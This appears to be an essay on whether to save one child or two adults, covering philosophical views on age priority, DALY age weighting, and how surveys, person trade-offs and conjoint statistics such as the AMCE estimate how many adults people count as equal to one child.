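The argument has trouble with very short extensions of life. Suppose two patients need the only dialysis place, and one would live for six months with it and the other for ten years. Harris admits that many people would choose the patient with ten years, but he still concludes that each person's wish to live deserves the same respect, however long they can expect to live, unless only one of them has had a fair innings. This position is consistent, but it means choosing between these two patients by tossing a coin.

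Some people object that age priority is discrimination, like favouring one race. Persad and colleagues reply that everyone who is now 65 was once 25, so a lasting rule treats people differently at different stages of life without putting any group at a permanent disadvantage. The philosopher Norman Daniels, whose view Tsuchiya describes, thinks a prudent person spreading a fixed amount of health care over a whole life would give up some care in extreme old age for a better chance of reaching it. This helps to justify limits on treatment for the very old, but it gives less support for saving a child over two adults of 40, who are still well short of a normal life span.

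### When one child outweighs two adults

The table applies these views to a child of 8 and adults of 40, all of whom would live to 80 if saved. It assumes that when everyone's claim is equal, the larger group should be saved. Each figure is the strength of the child's claim relative to one adult's.

| View | Child or one adult | Child or two adults |
|---|---|---|
| Equal worth (Harris) | Draw lots | Adults |
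| Fair innings of 70 (Harris) | Draw lots | Adults |
| Always the younger person (Lockwood) | Child | Not settled |
| Years lost | Child, 1.8 | Adults |
| Years lost, discounted at 3% | Child, 1.3 | Adults |
| Years lost, weighted by connection (McMahan) | Child, about 1.6 | Adults |
| Complete lives (Persad and colleagues) | Probably the adult | Adults |
| Weight for a short life (based on Williams) | Child, about 3.3 | Child |

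Only the last view favours the child here, because it counts the years ahead and also gives extra weight to someone who has lived only a short time. Counting years alone favours the child only once the adults are over 44, so a person who would save the child over two 30-year-olds needs a reason other than the number of years each would lose.

### Age in health policy

The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much health people lose to each disease, once weighted years of life differently by age. It measures losses in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which combine years lost to early death with years lived in poor health. *Quantifying the burden of disease* (Murray, 1994) set out the assumptions behind the measure. Tsuchiya explains that the age weights reflected the fact that adults generally support the young and the old.

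The weight for a year lived at age *x* was 0.1658 × *x* × e^(−0.04*x*), using the standard values given in *Economic Costs Associated with Motorbike Accidents in Kathmandu, Nepal*. It starts at zero, reaches about 1.5 at age 25 and falls to about 0.5 at 80. Persad and colleagues objected that the same reasoning would justify giving extra weight to anyone who is economically productive. *Burden of disease in Thailand* kept the 3 percent discount rate but omitted the age weights, on the grounds that children and older people should not count for less than adults.

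For deaths, however, the weights do not work against children in the way this suggests. A year of childhood counts for little, but a child who dies also loses all the heavily weighted years of early adulthood. With a life span of 80, the four possible combinations of age weights and discounting give these results:

| Method | Child of 8 | Two adults of 40 | Two adults of 50 | Sides equal when adults are about |
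|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain years | 72 | 80 | 60 | 44 |
| 3% discounting | 29.5 | 46.6 | 39.6 | 60 |
| Age weights | 81.6 | 73.3 | 48.7 | 37 |
| Both | 37.3 | 46.4 | 33.8 | 47 |

Counting years of life lost favours two 40-year-old adults over the child, but applying age weights without discounting favours the child. Discounting future years reduces the child's weighted loss much more than the adults'. With both adjustments, the weighted loss is greatest for a death at about ten. Solberg and Gamlund note that McMahan's account produces a similar curve without relying on how useful people are to others.

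According to the World Health Organization page *Disability weights, discounting and age weighting of DALYs*, the original 1990 study used both discounting and age weighting, while the 2001–2 study kept discounting but weighted all ages equally. The 2004 update restored the age weights but also included estimates without them. Later versions dropped both adjustments, and by 2016, according to Solberg and Gamlund, the death of a newborn counted as 86 lost years.

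Rules for treating individual patients have used age more cautiously. *Systemising triage*, a comparison of guidelines from the COVID-19 pandemic, found that only a few adopted a fair innings approach. The Australian and New Zealand Intensive Care Society favoured patients who had lived through fewer life stages, but only when their clinical priority was similar. Guidelines from Canada and Pakistan contained related proposals. Belgium's bioethics committee rejected the idea, and so did Spain's health ministry, which thought it violated equal human dignity. In Britain, children get some priority for organs and wait less time than adults for a liver, according to *An Empirically Informed Analysis of the Ethical Issues Surrounding Split Liver Transplantation*.

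Agencies that compare treatments by the quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) they produce have to decide whether one QALY should count the same for a child as for an adult. Even with equal weights, curing a child of a fatal illness usually produces more QALYs, because the child has longer to live. Giving children's QALYs extra weight would add to that advantage, and Petrou (2022), in *Methodological challenges surrounding QALY estimation for paediatric economic evaluation*, finds the evidence for doing so unsettled. Studies of what people pay to reduce health risks put a higher value on children, but they mostly record parents' choices for their own families. Measuring children's QALYs is also a problem, because researchers have mostly asked adults how bad a child's illness is.

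Surveys have not settled the question either. Petrou describes one that asked 587 people in England two kinds of question. When they chose between options that differed in several ways, age made little difference to their choices once the size of the health gain was taken into account. When they had to say how large one group must be to count as much as another, they tended to give more weight to people aged 20 to 40 than to anyone younger or older.

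## What can be inferred from one answer, and from a series of them?

A single answer to the base case limits how much more a respondent can value a child's life than an adult's, or how little, assuming the values of the lives on each side can be added. Let an adult's life weigh 1 and a child's life weigh *c*, so the two adults together weigh 2. Then *c* is at most 2 for a respondent who saves the adults and at least 2 for one who saves the child. If *c* is exactly 2, the sides are equal and either answer fits.

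One answer sets only wide limits on *c*. Nora, whose *c* is 1, and Omar, whose *c* is 1.5, both save the adults, and so would someone who thought a child counted for a tenth of an adult. Someone who saves the child could have a *c* of 2.1 or a million. We also can't tell from one answer whether the person adds up lives at all. Ruth saves the adults although no value of *c* describes her, and someone who tosses a coin, as Taurek would, saves them half the time.

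### Pairs that separate the principles

People who agree on the base case may choose differently when given other pairs. The table assumes that the child is 8, adults are 40 unless another age is given, and all survivors live to 80. The two principles that give a child a fixed weight treat adults of all ages alike. "Either" means the principle gives no preference, although a respondent who is forced to choose will still give an answer.

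| Principle | Child or two adults (base case) | Child or one adult | One adult or two | Child or two 70-year-olds | Child or ten adults | Two children or one adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number only (Nora) | Adults | Either | Two | 70-year-olds | Adults | Children |
| Number first, then youth (Ruth) | Adults | Child | Two | 70-year-olds | Adults | Children |
| A child counts 1.5 (Omar) | Adults | Child | Two | 70-year-olds | Adults | Children |
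| A child counts 3 | Child | Child | Two | Child | Adults | Children |
| Years lost | Adults | Child | Two | Child | Adults | Children |
| Fair innings of 70 | Adults | Either | Two | Child | Adults | Children |
| Youth first, then number | Child | Child | Two | Child | Child | Children |
| Adults first, then number | Adults | Adult | Two | 70-year-olds | Adults | Adult |
| Equal chances | Either | Either | Either | Either | Either | Either |

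Six of the nine principles save the adults in the base case. One of them, "adults first", would also save a single adult over the child, so the answer "adults" does not show that the number of lives made a difference. The choice between two children and one adult exposes this principle. Because the children are both younger and more numerous, the question also catches people who are not reading. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) used a similar check in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, which asked people which of two patients should get a kidney. In a few questions, the transplant would shorten one patient's life, and the researchers discarded any session in which a participant failed such a check.

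Ruth and Omar give the same answers in every column. Their answers differ only with larger groups, the smallest being three children and four adults. Omar saves the children, because 3 times 1.5 is 4.5, which is more than four, while Ruth saves the adults.

Nora is also hard to identify, because if she happens to name the child over one adult, her answers match Ruth's and Omar's throughout the table.

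### What the answerer fills in

The table specifies ages, but a short question about "a child" and "two adults" does not. Two people who both compare the years of life lost may give opposite answers because one pictures adults of 40 and the other adults of 50.

People may assume the sex of the adults, or take them for a couple with children at home, or even for the parents of the child in danger. They may wonder whether the child ran into the road. They may also assume that one of the two outcomes will happen if the rescuer does nothing, which turns a choice between two rescues into a choice about whether to intervene. Such details affect people's judgments. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) described kidney patients by eight features that people consider morally relevant, including how many children depend on them and how many violent crimes they have committed.

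A telephone survey shows how much an unstated assumption can matter. In *Discounting Human Lives*, Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1991) asked roughly 1,000 households in Maryland to choose between a programme that would save lives today and one that would save lives in 25 or 100 years. Each person answered twice, with different numbers of lives. Among those who chose the present both times, 47% explained that people in the future would be saved some other way. They did not think anyone had to die for their choice, so we can infer little from their answers about how they weigh present lives against future ones. In the base case, someone might save the child because they assume the two adults could help each other out of the water.

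Adding detail to a question does not always help. Cropper and colleagues deliberately kept their question vague because people in early trials who read about real programmes, such as toxic waste clean-up, focused on the programme instead of the timing. The survey also asked people for their reasons, which can reveal an assumption without adding a new one to the question.

### Finding the switching point

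A series of questions narrows the limits on *c*. The researcher keeps one child on one side and adds adults to the other until the answer changes. If a woman saves the child over four adults but saves five adults over the child, her switching point is five, and her *c* lies between 4 and 5. The researcher can double the number of adults each time and, once the answer changes, try numbers in between. This finds any switching point up to 1,000 in at most 20 questions.

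Most surveys ask each person far fewer questions. Cropper and colleagues varied the number of future lives in the first question. People who chose to save lives now then heard the question again with more future lives at stake, and people who chose the future heard it with fewer. Two answers reveal little about one person, but the whole sample shows how exchange rates are spread across the population. This works even if each person answers only one question. Suppose a researcher randomly divides people into three groups. In the first group, 30% save one adult over the child. In the second, 50% save two adults, and in the third, 70% save three. About 20% of the population must then have a *c* between 1 and 2, and another 20% a *c* between 2 and 3.

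A switching point gives an exchange rate, which is not always the same as the weight of one life. Some people may value each additional life less than the one before. If the value of saving a group grows with the square root of its size, four adults count only twice as much as one. Someone who values groups this way, and thinks a child counts twice as much as an adult, will be indifferent between saving one child and saving four adults. So will someone who counts every life in full and thinks a child counts four times as much as an adult. Asking about larger groups in the same ratio does not distinguish these two people, because both would also be indifferent between ten children and forty adults. Cropper and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their questions cannot separate the two possibilities.

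### Why no series proves lexical priority

In the Maryland survey, about 40% of respondents still chose to save lives now when the future programme would save up to 3,000 lives after 25 years or 7,000 after 100 years. Cropper and colleagues suggest that these people might have switched to the future programme at a higher number, or that they might give present lives lexical priority, so that no number of future lives would be enough.

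Further questions of the same kind cannot settle which explanation is right. If someone saves one child over a million adults, any *c* above a million predicts that answer. If they save the child every time in a finite series, a *c* above the largest number of adults tried fits all their answers, so the series shows only that any switching point lies above that number. But a single considered switch to saving the adults is enough to show that youth does not have lexical priority over number.

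The same limit applies to someone who puts number first, as Ruth does. Her choice of 1,001 adults over 1,000 children shows only that her *c* can be no higher than 1.001. Larger groups bring this upper bound closer to 1, but they never rule out a weight slightly above 1.

A population can give better evidence than one person. In a second survey of about 600 households around Washington, the share who chose to save lives now stayed at about 44% as the number of lives that could be saved fifty years later rose from 1,000 to 15,000. If these people had ordinary weights of widely varying sizes, some should have switched in that range. Cropper and colleagues take the flat share as further evidence of lexical priority. But of the people who still chose the present when the delay was only 25 years, 30% said that better technology would save the future lives as well. These respondents did not accept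 that anyone would die, so their answers don't show lexical priority, which means choosing the smaller group even while accepting that the larger one will die.

Lexical priority is also easy to confuse with caring about only one thing, which Goswami, Mitra and Sen (2021) call a dominant preference in *A characterization of lexicographic preferences*. Someone who cares only about age has no reason to save two 40-year-olds instead of one. Someone who puts youth first and number second would save the two, because they go by number when the ages are equal. The choice between one adult and two can therefore distinguish these people, even though both would save one child over any number of adults.

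Researchers who study health choices sometimes delete answers that look lexical, as Goswami and colleagues report, because no exchange rate describes them. This can change the result considerably. Cropper and colleagues found an average yearly discount rate of about 8% for lives saved in 25 years, which fell to about 6.5% when they excluded people who thought that future lives would be saved anyway. One life today is worth about seven lives in 25 years at the higher rate and about five at the lower rate. In a survey about children and adults, deleting everyone who never switches would remove the people who care most about saving the child, and the average exchange rate would fall. Reporting the median avoids the problem as long as fewer than half never switch, since the median does not depend on how high their switching points are.

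### Scores and chances

So far, each person has followed a principle without error. In practice, people sometimes give different answers to the same question, and a random utility model allows for this. Each option has a score, and people choose the higher-scoring option more often, but not always. If *C* is the score of the child's side and *A* the score of the adults' side, the usual logistic version of the model is:

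P(save the child) = e^*C* / (e^*C* + e^*A*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*C* − *A*))

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, fitted this formula to about 15 million decisions from the Moral Machine. They gave each kind of person and animal a score and added up the scores in each group. Suppose a child scores 1.0 and an adult 0.6. Against one adult, the child is ahead by 0.4, and the formula gives the child a 60% chance of being saved. Two adults score 1.2 together, so the child is behind by 0.2 and the chance falls to 45%. It falls to 31% against three adults and below 1% against ten.

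The exchange rate in this example is 1.0 divided by 0.6, or about 1.7 adults to one child. Doubling both scores leaves this rate unchanged but changes the child's chance of being chosen to 69% against one adult and 40% against two. The percentages depend on how consistently people answer as well as on how they value the lives, so two surveys could find the same exchange rate but very different majorities.

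The model can also include reasons other than who is in danger. Agrawal and colleagues subtracted a penalty from a group's score if the car had to swerve to save it, and another if its members were crossing illegally. With a swerving penalty of 0.3, the child's chance of being chosen over two adults is 38% when the car must swerve to save the child and 52% when it must swerve to save the adults, so the majority choice changes even though the scores before penalties stay the same. Someone who decides, without saying so, that one option is inaction may be adding a similar penalty.

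Adding up individual scores was not enough to explain the Moral Machine decisions. The model with both penalties had 22 adjustable numbers. A neural network with more than 3,000 predicted people's choices better once it had enough data, which suggested that the simpler model missed a systematic pattern. Agrawal and colleagues removed much of the difference in accuracy by adding principles to the simpler model about how the two groups differ, for example in age or sex. People seem to respond to the contrast between a young group and an old one as well as to the individuals in each. This is a reason to be careful with the limit of 2 on *c*, which assumes that each life adds a fixed amount regardless of who is in the other group.

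### Wavering people and firm camps

If 45% of answers in a survey favour the child over two adults, each person might have a 45% chance of choosing the child on any occasion, or 45% of people might always save the child and the rest always save the adults. Researchers can't tell these two cases apart from one answer per person, however many people take part.

Asking the same people again shows whether a 45/55 split comes from people wavering or from two groups with firm views. If everyone wavers, choosing independently each time with the same 45/55 odds, two answers from the same person match only about half the time (0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505). If everyone has a firm view, the two answers always match.

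In the second experiment of the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, 82 people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Some pairs of patients appeared twice in each session, with the positions of the patients and the order of their features shuffled. The most divisive pair set a patient who would gain 10 years of life against one who would gain 20 but was worse off or less deserving on some other features. Overall, 52.9% of answers favoured the patient who would gain 10 years. Yet on average, each person gave their own usual answer about 86% of the time, compared with about 60% expected from random answers. Most of the division therefore came from disagreement between people, and a smaller part from individuals changing their answers.

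Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, found a similar amount of inconsistency in questions about political candidates, immigrants, housing and other subjects. They repeated eight published studies and asked each person the first question again a few moments later. The two answers matched 77% of the time on average. This is close to the 86% result, because someone who gives her usual answer 86% of the time will give matching answers to two questions about 76% of the time.

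Clayton and colleagues assume that each person has a real preference and sometimes reports the opposite by mistake. If *t* is the chance of a mistake and mistakes are independent, a person's two answers to the same question match with probability 1 − 2*t*(1 − *t*), because they match when both are right or both are wrong. A match rate of 75% implies that *t* is about 15%. Mistakes also move every percentage closer to 50. At that rate of mistakes, if 10% of people really preferred to save the child, about 22% of answers would favour the child.

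The chance of a mistake may vary between questions. Clayton and colleagues found no systematic difference in error rates between pairs of options, except in extreme and artificial cases. In the kidney study, by contrast, people gave their usual answer 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed, and 86 to 88% of the time when opinion was divided. Keswani and colleagues also found that people were less consistent when the two patients' scores were close, as a random utility model would predict. These findings probably differ because the studies used different kinds of questions, since options that vary at random in many ways are seldom as lopsided as a choice between one child and 1,000 adults. A series that runs from one adult to 1,000 will contain both hard and easy questions, so correcting them all by the same error rate would be a mistake.

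It can also be unclear why someone's answers to a repeated question change. Among 404 people who completed at least three sessions, Keswani and colleagues found that such answers changed 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the question. Some people seemed to simplify their approach over time and consider fewer features, while others varied without a clear pattern. Someone who saves the child in three sessions and the adults in the next three has probably changed her mind. If her answers alternate, she may be undecided, inattentive, or choosing at random on principle.

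### Majorities that go in a circle

Pooling answers can also create an inconsistency that no individual has. Suppose three people each rank the options of saving the child, saving the adults and tossing a coin to decide whom to save.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | Child | Adults | Coin toss |
| Jonas | Adults | Coin toss | Child |
| Lena | Coin toss | Child | Adults |

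All three rankings make sense. Maya wants to save the child, but if she can't, she would rather save two people for certain than toss a coin. Jonas wants to save as many people as possible, and a coin toss at least gives the adults a chance. Lena thinks everyone should have an equal chance, but if someone must decide, she wants the child to be saved.

When the options are compared two at a time, Maya and Lena prefer saving the child to saving the adults, Maya and Jonas prefer saving the adults to tossing a coin, and Jonas and Lena prefer tossing a coin to saving the child. The majority preferences form a circle, so they break transitivity, the property that whoever ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. Each person's own ranking is transitive, but a researcher who saw only the majority answers might conclude that people have no coherent view. The same could happen with a language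 model if different wordings of the question produced different rankings, each internally consistent, and the researcher pooled them.

*Complexities of Majority Voting* explains that, leaving ties aside, a single majority is certain to exist only when there is one issue with exactly two options. With a third option, a different majority may form for each pair.

One person can also make circular choices by following a rule that sounds reasonable. Goswami and colleagues describe an idea from the psychologist Amos Tversky, in which a person decides by the most important consideration only if the options differ enough on it. Suppose a man saves the larger group if it has at least two more people, and the younger group otherwise. He saves one child over two 40-year-olds, and two 40-year-olds over three 70-year-olds, but three 70-year-olds over one child. Tversky found such circular choices in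 experiments with gambles, although later experiments have not clearly confirmed them. To distinguish such a rule from a clash between several people's rankings, a researcher has to look at each person's answers separately.

### The average marginal component effect

Many surveys change several attributes at once. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between two options whose attributes, such as the age and number of people in each group, vary at random. Researchers usually summarise the answers with the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto introduced in 2014 in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines the AMCE as the average change in the probability that people choose an option when one attribute changes and the others stay fixed. The average covers all respondents and all combinations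 of the other attributes, weighted by how often each combination occurs.

An average marginal component effect (AMCE) can favor one group even when most respondents would spare the other if the two were the same size. In a hypothetical survey, every question sets a younger group against an older one. Each group has one to five people, drawn at random, so the groups are the same size in a fifth of the questions. Of the respondents, 40% always spare the younger group. The other 60% spare the larger group, or the older one if the sizes are equal.

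For the 40%, changing a group from old to young raises its chance of survival from 0 to 1, an effect of +1. For the 60%, the change makes no difference in the four-fifths of questions where number decides and has an effect of −1 in the other fifth. The AMCE for youth is therefore 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4 − 0.12 = +0.28. Being young makes a group 28 percentage points more likely to survive on average, although 60% of respondents prefer the old when nothing else differs. If people also gave the wrong answer 15% of the time, as in the studies that Clayton and colleagues repeated, the measured AMCE would be only about 0.20.

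The result depends on the design of the survey. If the two groups were the same size in four-fifths of the questions instead of one-fifth, the AMCE would be 0.4 − 0.48 = −0.08 with the same respondents. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai emphasise that an AMCE depends on how often each combination of attributes appears. For the same reason, researchers can't read an AMCE as an exchange rate. In the survey with groups of one to five, Omar's own AMCE for youth is 0.40 if he splits ties evenly, and Ruth's is 0.20. If every group had one or two people, both would have an AMCE of 0.50, even though Omar would still count a child as 1.5 adults and Ruth would still put number first.

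*What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) criticises political scientists who treat the AMCE as a measure of what the majority wants. *Conjoint Controversy* (Imai, 2020) reproduces its example of a five-voter election. Three voters care most about party, want a Republican, and prefer a man when both candidates belong to the same party. The other two care most about gender and want a woman. When a man runs against a woman, the man wins three of the four possible contests by three votes to two. He loses the fourth by five votes to none, so women receive 11 of the 20 votes. The AMCE for being a man is −1/15, even though three of the five voters prefer men.

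The AMCE is an unreliable guide to what the majority prefers because it combines the direction of a preference with its strength. A few people who always act on a preference can outweigh many who hold the opposite preference but rarely act on it. Abramson and colleagues therefore show how to calculate limits on the share of people who prefer a given feature. Such limits are easy to calculate for the survey about age, if everyone has some preference about age and acts on it at least when the numbers tie. An AMCE of +0.28 then means that the share who prefer the young could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. Only an AMCE above 0.40 would guarantee that a majority prefer the young.

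Bansak, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto replied in defence of the AMCE. As Imai summarises their view, the AMCE correctly describes how much an attribute changes a candidate's share of the vote, on average. In the survey about age, a group does receive 28 percentage points more of the votes for being young. Imai thinks both sides are right about what the AMCE measures and disagree only about whether it is useful for studying elections.

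The best measure depends on the purpose of the survey. *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments* (2021) distinguishes between learning what people prefer and estimating how an attribute affects their choices. An AMCE suits a researcher who wants to predict how often people will spare the younger group across a known mix of accidents. To learn whether most people put youth before number, a researcher needs to estimate each person's preferences and then count how many people hold that priority. This requires more answers per person, or a statistical model to make up for the missing ones.

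## How many adults do people count as equal to one child?

Surveys that compare children with adults of 40 or 55 mostly find that one child counts, on average, as 1 to 1.5 adults. A survey that compared 20-year-olds with 60-year-olds found a much higher ratio, seven to one. Hardly any surveys have asked people to choose between one child and two adults, so any estimate of how they would choose has to rely on similar comparisons.

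### How a person trade-off works

Most of this evidence comes from person trade-offs, which vary the size of one group until the respondent finds both groups equally worth helping. In a large Australian survey, reported in *Are Health Gains to Children and Adolescents More Important Than Health Gains* (Peasgood, De Silva Perera and colleagues, 2026), respondents watched a six-minute video, then read about two health programmes and said which one a decision-maker should choose. One programme might give 100 eight-year-olds two more years of life, while the other would give the same to 100 adults aged 40.

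If a respondent picks the children, the next question still offers 100 adults but fewer children, perhaps 50. The number of children falls again if she still prefers them, and rises part of the way back if she switches to the adults. After three such questions, the researchers take the midpoint between the last two group sizes as the number of children she considers as worth helping as 100 adults. If that number is 80, her exchange rate is 1.25 adults to one child.

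Someone who prefers ten children to 100 adults is then asked to choose between one child and 100 adults. If she chooses the child, the researchers record half a child as equal to 100 adults, an exchange rate of 200 adults per child. This number is a convention. Peasgood, Bailey and colleagues (2024) explain in the survey's plan, *Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol for a mixed methods Person Trade*, that people who would never switch have no exchange rate, and that assigning them one keeps their answers in the average.

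They also discuss two weaknesses of the method. Because the groups differ only in age, the question may lead people to give age more weight than they otherwise would. The method also assumes that benefits to different people add up. Someone who agrees with Taurek rejects that assumption, so an exchange rate calculated from her answers would not represent her view.

### Seven 60-year-olds for one 20-year-old

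*Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994) reports on telephone surveys of about 3,000 American households, including the Maryland survey about present and future lives. Only the national sample of about 1,000 households and half of a Washington-area poll were asked about age. The question described two medical programmes that cost the same, with enough money for only one. One would save 200 people from diseases that kill 20-year-olds (30- or 40-year-olds in some versions), and the other would save a different number from diseases that kill 60-year-olds.

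A follow-up question raised the number of 60-year-olds for people who had chosen the younger group and lowered it for everyone else. The researchers combined both rounds of answers to estimate how many people would choose the younger group at each ratio. For example, if 80% of people choose the younger group at first, and 70% of those choose it again when the older group grows to 1,000, then 56% of the whole sample (0.8 × 0.7) would save one younger person over five 60-year-olds. This assumes that nobody who first chose the older group would switch when it grew.

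The national survey produced these results:

| 60-year-olds saved per younger person | Chose the 20-year-olds | Chose the 40-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 92% |
| 1.25 | 84% | 89% |
| 2 | 85% | 86% |
| 3 | 86% | 83% |
| 5 | 56% | 50% |
| 10 | 48% | 39% |
| 17.5 | 45% | 45% |
| 30 | 40% | 40% |

At three to one, 86% chose the 20-year-olds, and at five to one, 56% did, so about 30% of people had an exchange rate between three and five. Another 40% had a rate above 30. After smoothing the uneven figures, Cropper and colleagues put the median at about seven 60-year-olds for one younger person, whether that person was 20 or 40. (Elsewhere in the paper they give eight for a 20-year-old, seven for a 40-year-old and eleven for a 30-year-old.)

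This result compares young or middle-aged adults with older ones, not children with working-age adults, because nobody answered a question about anyone under 20. The similar medians for 20- and 40-year-olds suggest that a typical respondent would save two 40-year-olds over one 20-year-old.

Years of life explain only part of the preference for saving younger people. By the paper's figures, saving 200 people aged 20 yields as many years as saving 600 people aged 60, so someone who counted only years would have an exchange rate of three. Yet 40% of people chose to save 200 people aged 40, who would gain 7,600 years in total, over 6,000 people aged 60, who would gain 120,000. The interviewers did not mention life expectancy, but few people can have believed that a 20-year-old has seven times as long to live as a 60-year-old. Self-interest doesn't explain the preference, since younger and older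 respondents had similar exchange rates.

Some of the 40% might never switch, however many 60-year-olds were at stake. The national survey checked for this only in its questions about present and future lives. With a ten-year delay, 28% of people still chose to save lives now at the highest number of future lives, but only 12% said that no number would change their minds. More than half of the 28% would therefore switch at some higher number.

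### Children against adults of 40 and 55

The Australian survey, conducted in 2023, had 2,098 respondents aged 16 and over. It compared adults of 40 or 55 with younger patients of 13 ages, from one month to 24 years. Treatment would give patients two or five more years of life, or prevent pain, distress or trouble moving around. Half the respondents could answer "no preference", and the main results come from this half.

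On average, a patient aged 6 to 18 usually counted as 1 to 1.3 adults aged 40, or 1.1 to 1.4 adults aged 55. The type of benefit changed these ratios most for the youngest patients. When the benefit was extra years of life, babies and two-year-olds each counted as less than one adult. When it was pain relief, even they counted as more than one adult, usually at least 1.2.

Peasgood and colleagues compare their results with those of a British survey. When the benefit was five more years of life, a patient aged 5 to 25 counted as 1.09 to 1.29 40-year-olds in that survey, or 1.3 to 1.89 55-year-olds. A newborn counted as 0.74 of a 40-year-old. Another Australian study, which asked people to choose between options that differed in several ways, put children and teenagers at 1.11 to 1.13 adults.

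All these averages are below 2, but that doesn't mean most people would save two adults over one child. When the benefit was two more years of life, 45% of the Australians preferred the younger patients, 28% preferred the adults and 27% had no preference. Some people on each side would help one patient of their preferred age before 100 of the other age.

An average can hide large differences between people. Suppose the 45% all count 50 children as equal to 100 adults, the 28% count 100 children as equal to 50 adults, and everyone else counts 100 children as equal to 100 adults. The average group sizes are then 77.5 children and 86 adults, a ratio of 1.11, which is similar to the published weights. Yet 45% of these people count one child as equal to two adults, so the base case is a tie for them. If they valued children slightly more, nearly half the sample would save the child.

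The researchers used this measure, the ratio of means, because it limits the effect of extreme answers. If one person counts a child as 200 adults and another counts an adult as 200 children, the ratio of means is 1. A simple average of their exchange rates would be about 100, because the second person's rate of 1/200 adds almost nothing to the total.

The survey also tested whether people's exchange rates were consistent. For example, how someone compares four-year-olds with 14-year-olds, and 14-year-olds with 40-year-olds, predicts how they will compare four-year-olds with 40-year-olds. For 55% of people, the predicted and actual group sizes differed by fewer than 20 patients. The other 45% may still have answered carefully. Someone might count 50 younger patients as equal to 100 older ones for any age gap, but never go further. That view is clear, but multiplying the first two exchange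 rates would wrongly predict the third.

### What people have in mind

Respondents were told to assume that both groups would gain the same health benefit, with no long-term effects. Even so, 65% said they had considered how illness would affect a child's health later in life, and 68% had considered that adults might be parents who need time with their children.

De Silva, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *A qualitative study to understand public views on the relative value of*, interviewed 41 Australians while they answered the same questions. Many thought the benefit of two extra years depended on a person's age. One man reasoned that five more years would take a 12-year-old to 17, old enough to care about travelling abroad. Another preferred to help 12-year-olds over two-year-olds because a two-year-old "is not very aware of themselves and others". Fifteen people used a version of the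 fair innings argument, particularly when the adults were 55, while others favoured adults because they had families to support.

People also disagreed about who copes better with illness. Nineteen chose the child because they thought adults could adapt more easily, while eight thought children could. The exchange rates therefore combine a concern for youth with guesses about what each patient would do with the time, how they would cope and who else would suffer.

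People favour children less when asked general questions than when choosing between groups. When asked about medical care that extends life, 55% of the Australian sample said that every age should have the same priority, 33% would put children first and 12% would put adults first. More than 46% of the answers to the trade-off questions conflicted with the same person's general answers. The general questions compared everyone up to 18 with everyone older, so someone who favours teenagers but not babies could not answer accurately. Some interviewees gave this explanation themselves, while others thought that the health service should find more money instead of ranking patients.

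A Hungarian survey shows a similar division. In *Child- versus adult-perspective composite time trade-off valuations*, Pangestu, Roudijk and colleagues (2025) asked 200 people, representative of Hungarian adults by age and sex, whether a child's life is worth more than an adult's because children have more ahead of them. Of these, 34% agreed, 28% were neutral and 38% disagreed. Only 7.5% agreed strongly and 8% disagreed strongly.

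Responses to the Hungarian statement are hard to convert into a number of adults per child. Omar would agree with it, since he counts a child as 1.5 adults, but he would still save the two adults. The statement also gives a reason for putting children first, so someone who puts them first for another reason, such as their vulnerability, might disagree with it. If everyone who was neutral or disagreed valued a child no more than an adult, at most 34% would have a reason based on age to save one child over two adults.

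In focus groups for *Valuing child and adolescent health* (Powell, Rowen and colleagues, 2021), thirty British adults had no strong preference for putting children's health before that of working-age adults. In a separate exercise, they chose between a longer life in poor health and a shorter one in good health. They were least willing to give up years of life when they imagined someone else's ten-year-old child. People who are reluctant to shorten a child's life therefore do not always put children first when resources are scarce.

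Decisions about real treatments suggest some priority for the young. *Social value of a childhood QALY* (2026) examines Australian drug funding decisions from 2005 to 2023 and finds that treatments for children were more likely to be recommended than treatments for adults. The difference remained after the analysis accounted for cost-effectiveness, the size and certainty of the benefit, and the effect on the government budget. This is evidence of a preference among officials and advisers, but it does not show how many adults they would count as equal to one child.

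### Which children come first

*Systematic Review of the Relative Social Value of Child and Adult Health* (Peasgood, Howell and colleagues, 2023) drew 81 results from 88 studies. Of these results, 42 favoured children and 12 favoured adults. The rest supported equal priority or were mixed or unclear. This count gives small studies as much influence as large ones and ignores how strong each preference was. The review also left out studies that only measured how much people value preventing a death, because that value depends on how long they expect the person to live, so most of its evidence is not about rescues.

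When studies compared children of different ages, nine results favoured older children, six favoured younger ones and five were mixed. Petrou describes some evidence that value rises through childhood and falls later in adult life. The Australian results for extra years of life are similar. On average, they switched from favouring the adults to favouring the younger patients as the latter's age rose from four to six. Across all benefits combined, 16-year-olds had the highest weight.

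The American survey also produced a curve that rises and then falls, with a peak at age 28, but it does not show how people value children, because the youngest people in its questions were 20. With the average values Cropper and colleagues estimated, their formula makes the value of saving someone of age *A* proportional to *A*^1.6 × e^(−0.000104 × *A*^2.6). This formula gives a newborn a value of zero whatever the respondents say. Extended to an eight-year-old, it would make the child worth only about a third of a 40-year-old, but that figure comes from the shape the researchers chose for the curve.

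### Choosing between two people

Children also favour the young. In *Who would you save?*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 253 children aged 5 to 10, and their mothers, to choose which of two people to save when the two differed in age and sex. Even the youngest children did not treat all lives as equal, and older children gave more priority to the younger person. Cao and colleagues suggest that children gradually learn that old people have less time left. However, the study compared children of different ages at one time rather than following the same children as they grew up.

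The older children's choices were also easier to predict with a statistical model, and showed less preference for people of their own sex. The mothers favoured younger people and women. Every choice was between one person and one other, so these answers show which people were preferred but not how many adults count as equal to one child.

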